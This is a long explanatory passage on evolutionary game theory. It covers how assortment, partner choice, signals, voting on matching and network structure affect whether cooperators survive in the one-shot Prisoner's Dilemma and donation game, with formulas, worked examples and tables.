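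In reality, a hub may not have time to play with all its neighbors before someone reconsiders a strategy. Maciejewski and colleagues simulate this by having a random individual either start one interaction or compare its payoff with a neighbor's. Networks with hubs support more cooperation than uniform ones when interactions are rare, but almost the same amount when interactions are frequent.

Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2014), in *Games on graphs*, find that the payoff scheme strongly affects the outcome of some games. *Public goods games on any population structure* (2024) finds no difference between payoff schemes on uniform networks when payoffs have a weak effect, and describes totals as the more intuitive choice for real systems.

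### Which count fits which setting

Total payoffs suit cases where each encounter directly adds births or deaths. *Interaction rates, vital rates, background fitness and replicator dynamics* (Argasinski and Broom, 2017) models encounters that occur at a rate τ and lead on average to W births and d deaths each, so a population of n grows at the rate nτ(W − d). A male that enters twice as many contests, with the same average success in each, leaves twice as many offspring. Argasinski and Broom object to Taylor and Nowak's average payoffs because these ignore how many interactions each strategy has.

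Counting payoffs in births and deaths also sets the zero point, because an encounter that affects neither has a payoff of zero, the same as no encounter. Argasinski and Broom distinguish births and deaths caused by the game from those caused by unrelated events. Unrelated events affect both types equally, whereas a bonus attached to each encounter adds more to the payoff of the type with more encounters.

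Averages fit better than totals when time is limited and an individual with more partners spends less of it with each, because the extra partners then don't increase what it earns. Luthi and colleagues give this as one reason for averaging, along with the cost of maintaining relationships. They consider totals more realistic for social networks, since people with many connections have managed to establish and keep them. A fixed cost per link doesn't require averaging, because we can subtract it from each payoff and add up the results.

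When strategies spread by imitation, whether to use total or average payoffs depends on what people can see. People who copy their richest acquaintance respond to totals, while those who copy whoever did well in a typical encounter respond to averages. *Other ways of computing payoffs and other decision rules*, a textbook chapter, includes a model in which each individual plays one randomly chosen neighbor, so the expected payoff is the average over neighbors.

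### When links change slowly

The new payoff table assumes that links settle before strategies change. If strategies instead change much faster than links, they evolve on whatever network the population starts with. If everyone starts with a link to everyone else, defectors take over, as they do under random mixing.

Pacheco, Traulsen and Nowak simulated the cases in between, starting with 100 individuals who were all linked to each other and half of whom cooperated. For each ratio of speeds, they ran the model 100 times and counted how often cooperators took over. The results differed from the two extremes only when strategies changed between about 10 and 100 times as fast as links. The new payoff table therefore predicts the outcome even when strategies change up to about 10 times as fast as links. The exact range depends on how strongly payoffs influence copying.

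Yoshino and Masuda (2010), in *Evolution of cooperation is a robust outcome in the prisoner's dilemma*, repeated these simulations with both total and average payoffs. They kept b = 1 and c = 0.5 but lowered the propensity to 0.15, which made links sparser and the number of links per individual more unequal. Their players copied linked neighbors instead of random members of the population. Cooperators did well with either payoff if links changed quickly and enough cooperators were present at the start, although cooperation was slightly harder to maintain with average payoffs.

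The lower propensity raises the like-with-like ratio from 7.4 to about 16, well above the threshold of 9, which helps to explain why averaging payoffs reduced cooperation so little. But the reported shares of cooperators are averages over ten runs, so an intermediate value could mean either a lasting mixture or a takeover in some runs.

Yoshino and Masuda then swapped the lifetimes of cooperator–cooperator and defector–defector links, so that links between defectors lasted longest. The swap leaves the like-with-like ratio unchanged but raises the predicted barrier from about 17% to 71% when payoffs are totaled. Cooperation still survived under both counts, though over a narrower range of conditions. It also survived when the population started with a sparse network or when some individuals attracted many more links than others. Under birth–death updating, however, cooperation rarely lasted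 with either count, much as on static networks.

*Coevolution of Cooperation, Response to Adverse Social Ties and Network Structure* reviews models of changing networks in which individuals differ in how they respond to bad partners, and reports that more ways of responding lead to more cooperation. *Deterministic theory of evolutionary games on temporal networks* studies networks driven by how active individuals are, when payoffs have only a weak effect. There the original payoffs gain a term for local competition, in which one strategy's gain is the other's loss. This term acts like spite between strategies, and these networks don't help cooperators cluster.

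## Partners chosen by visible signs

Individuals can also choose partners before they play, using visible signs of who is likely to cooperate. The amount of assortment depends on how many candidates they see and how reliable the signs are. In most such models, α is zero when either type is absent and largest somewhere in between, much as with unequal meeting rates, so a barrier and a stable mixture again appear together. But defectors have a reason to fake the signs.

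### Picking one of several candidates

Besides the constant α described earlier, Eshel and Cavalli-Sforza (1982) proposed a model of partner choice called selective assortment. Each player meets k random candidates, sees what each one plays and picks one. Izquierdo and colleagues extend the model to any number of strategies and to players who look for a partner unlike themselves. Under positive assortment, a player picks a candidate with its own strategy if there is one, and otherwise picks any candidate. Under negative assortment, it picks a candidate with a different strategy if it can. A player's payoff includes only the encounters it starts.

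Under positive assortment, a cooperator ends up with a defector only if all k candidates defect, and a defector ends up with a cooperator only if all k cooperate. So

p = 1 − (1 − x)^k

q = x^k

α = 1 − (1 − x)^k − x^k.

With two candidates, α = 2x(1 − x), which peaks at 1/2 when half the population cooperates. In the donation game, cooperators do better when αb > c, which is possible only if the benefit is more than twice the cost. If b = 3 and c = 1, the two types do equally well when 2x(1 − x) = 1/3, so there is a barrier at x = 0.21 and a stable mixture at x = 0.79. Izquierdo and colleagues plot this game with 1 added to every payoff, making the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0. Their formulas for the average payoffs, R − (1 − x)^k(R − S) for cooperators and P + x^k(T − P) for defectors, give the same two points.

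For any k, α peaks at x = 1/2, where it equals 1 − 2^(1−k). The table shows what a larger sample does.

| Candidates, k | Largest α | b/c must exceed | Barrier and mixture, b = 3, c = 1 | Barrier and mixture, standard payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.21, 0.79 | 0.23, 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.33 | 0.13, 0.87 | 0.13, 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 1.07 | 0.08, 0.92 | 0.08, 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 1.002 | 0.04, 0.96 | 0.04, 0.93 |

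When cooperators are rare, a cooperator who sees k candidates is about k times as likely to find another cooperator as one paired at random. The same is true in Taylor and Nowak's model if cooperators meet each other k times as readily as they meet defectors. In an evenly split population, choosing among three candidates gives α = 0.75, while meeting one's own kind three times as readily as the other kind gives 0.5.

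No sample size makes full cooperation stable. A lone defector among cooperators has no other defector to pick, so it earns T. A lone cooperator among defectors has no other cooperator to pick, so it earns S. Izquierdo and colleagues show that, in any game, choosing partners this way does not change whether a population playing a single strategy is stable, except in borderline cases where payoffs tie. It does change the outcome from mixed starting points. As the sample size k grows, each strategy's payoff approaches what it earns against itself, so from most starting points the population ends up mostly playing whichever strategy does best against itself. In their version of the Traveler's Dilemma, three strategies earn 2, 3 and 4 against themselves. The first takes over under random mixing, but with large samples most populations end up mostly playing the third.

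Negative assortment doesn't help cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and it can hurt them in other games. In the snowdrift game used earlier, with two candidates, the stable share of cooperators falls from 50% to 14% if players look for the other type and rises to 86% if they look for their own. Cooperation can decline even where it is the better reply to both strategies. With T = 4, R = 5, S = 1 and P = 0, two candidates and negative assortment, a population that starts with fewer than 85% cooperators settles at about 15%. At that point, about 98% of a cooperator's encounters are with defectors, so it earns only about 1.1. A defector earns the same because it meets a cooperator 27% of the time.

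### What defectors would rather do

Positive selective assortment requires defectors, like cooperators, to prefer their own kind, although defectors earn more from cooperators. At the mixture for k = 2, b = 3 and c = 1, a defector who follows this rule meets a cooperator 62% of the time and earns 1.87, while one who picks at random meets a cooperator 79% of the time and earns 2.37. If all defectors picked at random, α would fall to x(1 − x), which never exceeds 1/4, and cooperators would die out. If defectors instead took a cooperator whenever they saw one, as cooperators do, p and q would be equal and defectors would win whatever the benefit.

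Another weakness is that the candidate gets no say and no payoff. If the chosen candidate also receives a payoff, with k = 2 and the same b and c, averaging payoffs over all encounters moves the barrier to 0.16 and the mixture to 0.84. Summing payoffs instead removes the mixture, and cooperators take over if they start above 19%, because common types start and receive many encounters with their own kind. Giving candidates a payoff therefore doesn't harm cooperators here, but whether the two types coexist again depends on how payoffs are counted.

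When both players must agree to a pairing, defectors can end up together without preferring each other. If the signs were also perfect, cooperators would accept only cooperators, so defectors could pair only with one another. Then α would be 1 at every x, and cooperators would take over.

One simple way to model consent with imperfect signs is the second model in Bergstrom's 2012 paper, often called "strangers in the night". Individuals meet at random, and a pair agrees to match with probability s if they are alike and with a smaller probability m if they are not. Yang and Yue (2019), in *Cooperation in an Assortative Matching Prisoners Dilemma Experiment with Pro-Social Dummies*, give the index as

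α = x(1 − x)(s² − m²) / [x(1 − x)(s − m)² + sm].

This is the α of Taylor and Nowak's model with r_CC = r_DD = s and r_CD = m. The unequal rates in their model can therefore arise even when players meet at random, if mixed pairs decline to play more often than matched pairs. The donation-game threshold given earlier, (b + c)/(b − c), applies to s/m.

### Signs that are sometimes wrong

In *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters*, Bergstrom derives the matching from players' preferences instead of assuming it. Each player has a label, such as a reputation based on partial information, that is sometimes wrong. Everyone sees the same labels and prefers a partner who looks cooperative, so those who look cooperative pair with each other, and those who look like defectors are left to pair among themselves.

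Let u be the share of cooperators who look cooperative and v the share of defectors who do. Among all those who look cooperative, the share of true cooperators is

G = ux / [ux + v(1 − x)],

and among those who look like defectors it is

H = (1 − u)x / [(1 − u)x + (1 − v)(1 − x)].

A cooperator is in the first pool with probability u and in the second with probability 1 − u, so p = uG + (1 − u)H. In the same way q = vG + (1 − v)H, and subtracting gives

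α = (u − v)(G − H).

Sobkowicz prints a plus sign between the two fractions in this formula, but his expressions for p and q give a minus. In the table, labels are right 80% of the time for both types, so u = 0.8 and v = 0.2.

| Share of cooperators, x | Cooperators among those who look cooperative, G | Cooperators among those who look like defectors, H | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.003 | 0.02 |
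| 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| 0.99 | 0.998 | 0.96 | 0.02 |

When cooperators are rare, most individuals who look cooperative are mislabeled defectors, so a cooperative label is of little use. When defectors are rare, most individuals who look like defectors are mislabeled cooperators. If 99% of the population cooperates, a defector that nobody wants as a partner still meets a cooperator 96% of the time, so exclusion barely lowers its payoff.

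With b = 3 and c = 1, the barrier is at x = 1/3 and the stable mixture is at x = 2/3, where both types earn 1.33. A stable mixture requires fairly accurate labels. If each type is labelled correctly with probability a, the largest α is (2a − 1)², so the benefit must exceed 1.6 times the cost when labels are 90% accurate, 2.8 times at 80% and 25 times at 60%.

Bergstrom (2002) gives a stability test that distinguishes imperfect labels from a constant α. In the donation game, a population of cooperators is stable if αb > c at x = 1, and a population of defectors is stable if αb < c at x = 0. A constant α can meet only one of these conditions, so one type wins. With imperfect labels, α is zero at both ends, so all-defection is always stable, all-cooperation never is, and cooperation can last only in a mixture. When b = 3 and c = 1, a constant α of 0.36 would let cooperators take over from any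 starting share. With labels that reach 0.36 only at an even split, cooperators need about a third of the population to spread and never grow beyond about two thirds.

Bergstrom notes that an earlier model by the economist Robert Frank (1987), in which the visible signs of two types only partly reveal which is which, also has a single equilibrium that contains both. Yang and Yue argue that in any realistic sorting process α should be zero at both ends, where one type is absent, because searching for a partner takes effort and cannot find a type that isn't there.

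### Cooperators who know what they are

Sobkowicz objects that players know their own type, whatever their label. In Bergstrom's model, a cooperator who looks like a defector must pair with another player who looks like a defector. Sobkowicz lets such a cooperator refuse and stay alone, since it expects only to lose c. Defectors accept anyone because they lose nothing by playing. The probabilities become p = uG and q = vx.

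Near x = 1, p approaches u and q approaches v, so α approaches u − v instead of zero. Defectors are rare there, and those who look like defectors now find no cooperator willing to play. Full cooperation is stable if (u − v)b > c. In the donation game with u = 0.8, v = 0.2, b = 3 and c = 1, the stable mixture disappears, and cooperators take over if they start above about 18%. The formula understates cooperators' payoff because it subtracts c even for those who have no partner. Without that subtraction, full cooperation is stable if (u − v)b > uc.

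The weak point is the assumption that cooperators refuse those who look like defectors. At x = 0.99, 96% of those who look like defectors are cooperators, so a cooperator who refused one would give up an expected gain of about 1.9. With b = 3 and c = 1, refusing is better only when fewer than a third of those who look like defectors are cooperators, that is, when x is below 2/3. Cooperators who knew how common cooperation was would stop refusing once x rose above 2/3, and the few defectors would find partners again. Self-knowledge therefore removes the mixture only if cooperators refuse those who look like defectors regardless of the odds.

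### Faking the sign

Both types gain from looking cooperative. At the mixture with 80% accurate labels, both types average 1.33, but a defector who looks cooperative earns 2.67 and one who doesn't earns 1. A mutation that made defectors look cooperative more often would therefore spread among them, and nothing in the model prevents this. If the share of defectors who look cooperative rose from 20% to just above 22%, the barrier and the mixture would merge and disappear, and defectors would take over.

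With a larger benefit, Bergstrom's mixture can survive when more of the defectors look cooperative. Sobkowicz finds that it can survive even the case he calls very good cheaters, in which most defectors look cooperative. If 90% of cooperators look cooperative, b must be at least about 7.9 times c when 60% of defectors do too, and 50 times c when 80% do. When the two shares are equal, the label carries no information and α is zero at every x.

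The same problem affects a green beard, a gene that gives its carriers a visible mark and a tendency to help others with the mark. *Extended inclusive fitness theory* lists such marks among the sources of assortment and traces the idea to Hamilton. A mutant that keeps the beard but stops helping would do better than the original. Signs can therefore support cooperation for long only if they are harder for defectors to display than for cooperators. Yang and Yue assume this when they describe honest people as often having traits that others cannot imitate. That may be true of some traits, such as a reputation built over years in front of witnesses, but a reputation is a record of past behavior, so the setting is no longer purely one-shot.

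Choosing also takes time and effort. In the two-candidate model, seeing a second candidate raises a cooperator's payoff by bx(1 − x), which is 0.5 at the mixture for b = 3 and c = 1. Cooperators would stop looking if the search reduced their payoff by more than that, and the gain shrinks further as defectors become rarer. Scientific American's *Choosiness for Cooperation* describes a model by British researchers in which both choosiness and cooperativeness can evolve. In that model, players leave a partner after a round instead of reading signs beforehand. The two traits can rise together because players whom others repeatedly leave do worse.

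### Voting on assortment

Nax and Rigos let the whole population decide how assortative its matching should be. At any moment α is the same for everyone, and each individual votes for more or less of it on the basis of its latest payoff. Someone in a pair of like players tends to vote for more assortment after a high payoff and less after a low one. Someone in a mixed pair does the reverse. The index then moves at the rate

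dα/dt = s·α(1 − α)(votes for more − votes for less),

where s sets the speed of the vote relative to changes in strategy.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the votes of mixed pairs cancel out, so pairs of like players decide the outcome. In a mixed pair, the defector has just earned T, the highest payoff, and votes for less assortment, while the cooperator has just earned S, the lowest, and votes for more. Under Nax and Rigos's assumptions about the payoffs, R is above the midpoint between T and S and P is below it, so cooperating pairs lean towards more assortment and defecting pairs towards less. In the donation game they lean equally strongly, so α rises exactly when more than half the population cooperates. If α also exceeds c/b, cooperators spread, and the population moves to full assortment and full cooperation. If fewer than half cooperate and α is below c/b, it moves to random mixing and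 defection. In the remaining cases, the outcome depends on how fast α changes relative to the share of cooperators.

With the standard payoffs, defecting pairs feel more strongly about α than cooperating pairs do, so α rises only if cooperating pairs outnumber defecting ones by about 2.8 to one. Cooperators and defectors can coexist at a constant α between 1/3 and 1/2, but voting makes this coexistence unstable. At α = 0.4, a third of the population cooperates, 20% of pairs cooperate and 53% defect, so α falls. At α = 0.47, cooperating pairs outnumber defecting ones by about five to one, so α rises. The tipping point is near 0.46. If votes change α slowly, α moves away from this point and the population drifts towards all cooperating or all defecting.

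Nax and Rigos compare full assortment with random mixing by adding newcomers from a randomly mixing population to a fully assortative, cooperative one and finding how many it can absorb and still recover. Cooperation does well by this test in most Prisoner's Dilemmas, though the exact payoffs matter. Faster voting helps cooperation when T + S is less than R + P and hurts it when T + S is greater. Nax and Rigos attribute assortment ending up either complete or absent to the assumption that maintaining it does not reduce payoffs, and suggest that if it did, assortment might stay at an intermediate level.

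According to *Strategy Assortativity and the Evolution of Parochialism* (Bilancini, Boncinelli and Tampieri, 2021), Jonathan Newton showed in 2017 that Alger and Weibull's findings on *homo moralis* preferences do not carry over when assortativity itself evolves.

### Cooperating only within a visible group

Bilancini and colleagues keep the degree of assortment fixed and let individuals respond to which of two groups others belong to. Group membership is visible to everyone and unrelated to cooperation. An individual can cooperate with everyone, with its own group only (parochialism), with the other group only, or with no one (egoism). With probability α it meets someone with the same strategy, and otherwise a random member of the population.

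Cooperating with everyone always loses to parochialism. Both kinds of player receive help from partners who share their strategy, but the parochial one saves c whenever it meets a stranger from the other group. Its real competitor is the egoist. Let β be the share of the population that belongs to a player's group. A parochial player gains b − c when it meets its own kind, and pays c when a random partner turns out to belong to its group, so it does better than an egoist if

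α(b − c) > (1 − α)βc.

This gives a threshold of α = βc/[b − (1 − β)c]. The paper has a plus sign before (1 − β)c, which does not follow from its payoff formulas, but the conclusions hold with either sign. The threshold is lower for the smaller group, whose members meet each other less often by chance and so give less help to egoists in their own group.

With b = 3, c = 1, and 80% of the population in one group and 20% in the other, the larger group becomes parochial if α exceeds about 0.29 and the smaller one if it exceeds about 0.09. At α = 0.2, everyone in the majority defects, while members of the minority cooperate in the 36% of their encounters that are with each other. The population reaches this state from any mixed start, so cooperation and defection coexist without an invasion barrier. This state also leads members of the minority to meet their own group more often than they would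 by chance, although nobody chose a partner by group.

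## Neighbours on a fixed network

Cooperators can end up beside other cooperators even if nobody recognizes or prefers its own kind. This happens when offspring settle next to their parents or people copy those around them, since both processes place individuals with the same strategy side by side. In the models below, individuals occupy fixed places on a grid or network whose links never change, and they play only with their neighbours. Neighbours also compete for the same places, which can cancel the advantage of living among cooperators. Whether it does depends largely on the update rule, which determines who replaces whom.

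### Shifting patches on a grid

In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May put cooperators and defectors on a square grid. Each player adds up its payoffs from games with the eight players around it. All the squares then update at once, each taking the strategy of the highest scorer among its occupant and that player's neighbors. The payoffs are R = 1, P = S = 0 and a T above 1. This is a borderline Prisoner's Dilemma, since a cooperator does no worse against a defector than another defector would. A slightly negative S gives similar results.

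For some values of T, the two types persist together in patches that never stop moving. Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, explain this by comparing scores where the patches meet:

- **Straight borders:** a cooperator at the border has five cooperating neighbors and scores 5, while the defector facing it has three and scores 3T. Cooperators advance if T is below 5/3.
- **Corners:** a defector at the corner of a block has five cooperating neighbors and scores 5T. This beats even a cooperator deep inside a patch, who scores 8, if T is above 8/5.

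Between 8/5 and 5/3, cooperators therefore advance along straight borders while defectors advance at corners. The average share of cooperators almost never depends on the starting arrangement. If players also play against themselves, as in much of Nowak and May's work, the range is 9/5 to 2.

Outside this range, the result depends more on the starting arrangement. A lone defector among cooperators scores 8T, so all eight neighbors copy it. The corners of the new block of defectors score only 5T, and if T is below 7/5, the surrounding cooperators soon convert every defector except the one at the center. The block then grows and shrinks forever. When T is between 5/3 and 8/3, a rectangle of cooperators at least three places wide can survive but can no longer expand along its straight sides.

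These results all depend on everyone changing strategy at once. Huberman and Glance (1993), in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, started with one defector in the middle of a 99 × 99 grid of cooperators. With simultaneous updating, they reproduced one of Nowak and May's symmetrical patterns. When they updated one player at a time and kept the other rules the same, everyone was defecting within about a hundred generations. They argue that individuals in natural populations rarely all update at the same time. They also found that cooperation recovered when players responded to out-of-date scores, and that longer delays led to more cooperation.

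But cooperators can survive one-at-a-time updating. Szabó and Fáth describe a noisier rule, in which a random player compares its score with a random neighbor's, and the larger the neighbor's lead, the more likely the player is to copy it. On a grid with four neighbors per player and a moderate amount of noise, cooperators and defectors coexist until T reaches about 1.07. This range of T is narrow because random updating makes the borders between patches ragged, which favors defectors.

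On that grid, cooperators die out at every T above 1 if the noise is close to zero or so large that scores hardly matter. But on networks where triangles of neighbours overlap throughout, cooperators can survive with almost no noise. Three cooperators in a triangle score 2 each, while a defector next to one of them scores T, so the defector is likely to copy its cooperating neighbour.

### The benefit must exceed the cost times the number of neighbors

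Simulations show what happens for particular payoffs but don't give a general condition. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, found one for the donation game on large networks where everyone has k neighbors. They assume that payoffs have only a weak effect on reproduction and use death–birth updating, where neighbors compete for a place left empty by a death. Selection then favors cooperators if

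b/c > k.

They use "favors" to mean that a lone cooperator takes over the population more often, and a lone defector less often, than either would if payoffs made no difference.

A ring, where everyone has two neighbours, illustrates the rule. Cooperators form one unbroken stretch, so only deaths at its two ends can change its length. In this example, b = 3 and c = 1.

- If the defector at the border dies, the cooperator next to the gap has one cooperating neighbor and scores b − 2c = 1. The defector on the other side scores 0.
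- If the cooperator at the border dies, the cooperator behind it has two cooperating neighbors and scores 2b − 2c = 4. The defector on the other side scores b = 3.

The cooperator's payoff is higher than the defector's by b − 2c = 1 in both cases, so the stretch of cooperators tends to grow. If b were less than 2c, it would tend to shrink.

The comparison is similar with more neighbours. A cooperator competing for an empty place has, on average, one more cooperator among its k − 1 other neighbours than a competing defector. It gains b from that extra cooperator but loses c for each of its k neighbours, so its average payoff differs from the defector's by b − kc. Both competitors receive the same benefit from the contested place.

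Under birth–death updating, individuals compete to reproduce instead. On the ring, the border moves only when one of the two individuals next to it reproduces. The cooperator there scores b − 2c and the defector scores b, so defectors have the advantage however large b is. They also have the advantage when each individual has more neighbors. On average, the cooperator has one more cooperator among its other neighbors than the defector does, but the defector also has the cooperator as a neighbor. Both therefore receive the same benefits on average, and only the cooperator bears a cost.

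Under a third rule, imitation updating, a random individual either keeps its strategy or copies a neighbor, with probabilities proportional to fitness. Cooperators then need b/c > k + 2, because the individual's own fitness now also affects which strategy it adopts.

Ohtsuki and colleagues tested the death–birth rule with a million simulated runs for each setting, in populations of 100 and 500. The results agreed well with the rule, and more closely in the larger population. The rule also held approximately on networks where individuals have different numbers of neighbors, with k as the average. In all these networks, b/c had to exceed k for selection to favor cooperators, but exceeding it slightly was not always enough.

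### The same assortment, different winners

The rule b/c > k describes which type takes over. To find out whether both can last, we need to know how their payoffs change with x. Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, begin by calculating who lives next to whom. When payoffs have a weak effect, neighborhoods settle long before x changes much, and for k above 2 they settle at

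p = [(k − 2)x + 1]/(k − 1)

q = (k − 2)x/(k − 1).

The index of assortativity α is therefore 1/(k − 1) at every x, a constant, as in Grafen's model of relatives. With three neighbors, α is 1/2, as it is for full siblings.

We can obtain this value by tracing the ancestors of two neighbors back in time. Each replacement takes one of the two lines of descent back to a random neighboring place. With probability 1/k, that is the place of the other line, and the lines merge. Otherwise the lines are two steps apart and must close one step twice. If h is the chance that lines one step apart ever merge, then

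h = 1/k + (1 − 1/k)h²,

and the solution below 1 is h = 1/(k − 1). This calculation assumes a very large network with few short loops. Neighbors whose lines merge have the same strategy, and the others are no more alike than strangers.

In the donation game, cooperators need b > kc to win under death–birth updating and can never win under birth–death updating, although α is the same under both rules. If α alone determined the outcome, as it does when relatives interact in a population that otherwise mixes, cooperators would win whenever b > (k − 1)c. For example, with k = 3, b = 2.5 and c = 1, cooperators earn 0.25 more per encounter than defectors on average, yet defectors take over. Average payoffs across the whole population don't predict the winner because individuals compete only with others nearby, and a cooperator's rivals also benefit from the cooperators around them.

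### When a network allows coexistence

Ohtsuki and Nowak show that the effect of local competition can be folded into the payoffs. Under death–birth updating, the population behaves like a randomly mixing one that plays this game:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R | S + m |
| **Defect** | T − m | P |

The correction is

m = [(k + 1)R + S − T − (k + 1)P] / [(k + 1)(k − 2)].

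The correction moves payoff from one type to the other, so it leaves the population's average payoff at a given x unchanged. It shrinks towards zero as k grows, and the model approaches random mixing. Taylor and Nowak (2007), in *Transforming the Dilemma*, treat networks as one of five mechanisms that change the payoff table in this way, along with direct reciprocity, indirect reciprocity, kin selection and group selection.

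Rare cooperators can invade if S + m > P, and rare defectors can invade if T − m > R. The two types therefore coexist if

P − S < m < T − R,

and the stable share of cooperators is

x = [m − (P − S)] / [(T − R) − (P − S)].

If the inequalities are reversed, so that T − R < m < P − S, the same formula gives an invasion barrier. Coexistence is possible only if defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector, as in the model with constant α. In the donation game both gains equal c, so one type always takes over. Cooperators do so when m > c, which simplifies to b > kc.

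The next table applies the formula to networks with three neighbors each. The last two columns give the corrections for the other update rules.

| T, R, P, S | P − S | T − R | m, death–birth | Outcome, death–birth | m, imitation | m, birth–death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.75 | defectors take over | −0.5 | −3 |
| 7, 4, 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 1.25 | coexistence, x = 1/8 | −0.5 | −4 |
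| 8, 5, 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | coexistence, x = 1/2 | 0 | −4 |
| 16, 15, 8, 0 | 8 | 1 | 3 | barrier at x = 5/7 | −1 | −9 |

With the standard payoffs, m is too small for coexistence even with k = 3 neighbours, and it shrinks as k grows. With payoffs of 8, 5, 1 and 0, cooperators and defectors still coexist at k = 4, but only 10% of players cooperate, and at k = 5 defectors take over.

In all four games, defectors take over under the other two update rules. For birth–death updating this is true of every Prisoner's Dilemma, because the correction is

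m = (R + S − T − P)/(k − 2),

and T > R and P > S make it negative. Ohtsuki and Nowak find that copying a random neighbor according to the difference in payoffs has the same effect as birth–death updating when payoffs matter little. This agrees with the disappearance of cooperators on the noisy grid when scores hardly matter. The coexistence seen there at moderate noise therefore depends on payoffs having a strong effect, which the replicator equation on graphs doesn't cover.

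Cooperators can persist on a network even when selection favors defectors by the usual long-run test. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, give σ, introduced earlier for populations split into communities, as (k + 1)/(k − 1) for death–birth updating. With three neighbors, σ is 2. If T = 7, R = 4, P = 1 and S = 0, then σR + S is 8 and T + σP is 9, so the test favors defectors, but the stable mixture still has 1/8 cooperators.

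Networks can also end coexistence. With the snowdrift payoffs used earlier (T = 4, R = 3, S = 1, P = 0) and four neighbours, m is 1.2 under death–birth updating. This exceeds T − R, so cooperators take over. Under birth–death updating m is zero, and half the population cooperates, as under random mixing.

### Finite networks and unequal links

Real networks are finite, and people spend more time with some neighbors than with others. In *Games on graphs*, Allen and Nowak (2014) study networks of N individuals that look the same from every position. They calculate the probability that two individuals separated by a random walk of n steps share a strategy by descent. As mutation becomes rare, the drop in this probability from n to n + 1 steps is proportional to Np_n − 1, where p_n is the probability that a random walk is back at its start after n steps. The first values are p_0 = 1, p_1 = 0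 and p_2 = 1/k.

Under death–birth updating, rivals for an empty place are two steps apart. A cooperator is more likely to pay the cost than its rival is, by the drop from zero steps to two, which is proportional to N − 2. Its neighbors are also more likely to cooperate than its rival's neighbors, by the drop from one step to three, which is proportional to N/k − 2. Selection therefore favors cooperators if

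b/c > (N − 2)/(N/k − 2).

With ten neighbours each, the threshold for b/c is 12.25 in a population of 100 and about 10.4 in a population of 500, which helps explain why the simulations fitted b/c > k better in larger populations. If everyone has at least half the population as neighbours, no benefit is large enough to favour cooperators. Under birth–death updating, rivals are only one step apart, so the difference in their benefits is proportional to −1 and never favours cooperators.

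If links differ in strength, k becomes the inverse of the sum of the squared shares of time an individual spends on each link. Someone who spends 70% of the time with one neighbor and divides the rest equally among nine others has an effective k of 2. Ohtsuki and colleagues suggested that many social networks might support cooperation because people have many contacts but few strong ones.

In 2017, Benjamin Allen and colleagues extended the condition to networks of any shape, with death–birth updating, averaged payoffs and weak effects of payoffs. Let t_n be the average time since two individuals separated by n random steps last had a common ancestor. Cooperators are favored if

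b/c > t₂/(t₃ − t₁).

If t₃ is no larger than t₁, no benefit is large enough for selection to favor cooperation. This happens on the star described earlier, because both one step and three steps from the hub end at a leaf, and from a leaf they end at the hub. Individuals on a star have nearly two neighbors on average, so b/c > k with the average k would wrongly predict that a benefit of twice the cost is enough. When the hub dies, the leaves compete for its place. They have all played only with the hub, so those who defected always scored c more than those who cooperated. Like b/c > k, the theorem predicts which type selection favors in the donation game, but it does not show that the two types can coexist.

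Szabó and Fáth describe a simulation that shows how hubs can help cooperators when players add up their payoffs. Two hubs are linked, one cooperating and one defecting, and each has 49 other neighbors. The defecting hub earns more at first, but its neighbors then copy it and stop giving it anything, while the cooperating hub's neighbors copy their hub and raise its score. Eventually the cooperating hub earns more, and others copy it.

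### Playing with some neighbors, competing with others

So far, individuals have played and competed with the same neighbors. Suppose instead that everyone plays with h others and competes with g others for empty places, and that l individuals are in both groups. In large networks with death–birth updating, selection then favors cooperators if

b/c > hg/l.

If individuals play and compete with the same four neighbours, the benefit must exceed four times the cost. It must exceed eight times the cost if they play with eight neighbours and compete with four of those, or if they play with four and compete with four but only two are in both groups. Cooperators do best when the two groups coincide. If the groups don't overlap at all, no benefit is large enough.

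Microbes may face this problem when they release a useful substance that spreads beyond their immediate neighbours. *Non-Local Interaction via Diffusible Resource Prevents Coexistence of Cooperators and Cheaters* (2013) finds that such spreading can prevent cooperators and cheaters from coexisting on a grid.

*Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* (2024) extends the replicator equation on graphs to games with more than two players. In one form of the equation, a strategy becomes more common when its players earn more on average than their immediate neighbors.

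## What the models share and where they disagree

In all the models that support cooperation in the one-shot game, cooperators meet cooperators more often than defectors do. Fletcher and Doebeli (2009), in *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism*, argue that this is the basic requirement behind every theory of how costly help evolves. If so, the index of assortativity α should largely predict each model's outcome, and it does for the donation game when payoffs are averaged. In other cases, the outcome also depends on how payoffs are combined and who competes with whom. The models differ most in what happens to α when cooperators are rare.

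### Help from oneself and help from others

Fletcher and Doebeli work with a public goods game in groups of N. Each cooperator pays c to add an amount B to a common pool, and all N members share the pool equally. They split an individual's payoff into the part it gives itself and the part it gets from the rest of its group. A cooperator gets B/N − c from its own contribution. If the average cooperator has e_C cooperators among its groupmates and the average defector has e_D, cooperators earn more when

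e_C − e_D > cN/B − 1.

In groups of two, e_C is p and e_D is q, so the condition takes the familiar form αb > c, with the partner's benefit B/2 in place of b and the cooperator's net cost c − B/2 in place of c.

If B/N is larger than c, a contributor gets back more than it gives up, and some biologists do not count the contribution as true altruism. When groups form at random, e_C equals e_D, and cooperators win exactly when B/N is larger than c. But if every group contains exactly one cooperator, e_C is 0 and e_D is 1, and cooperators lose even when B/N is larger than c. For example, in groups of four with B = 5 and c = 1, the cooperator earns 0.25 and each of its groupmates earns 1.25.

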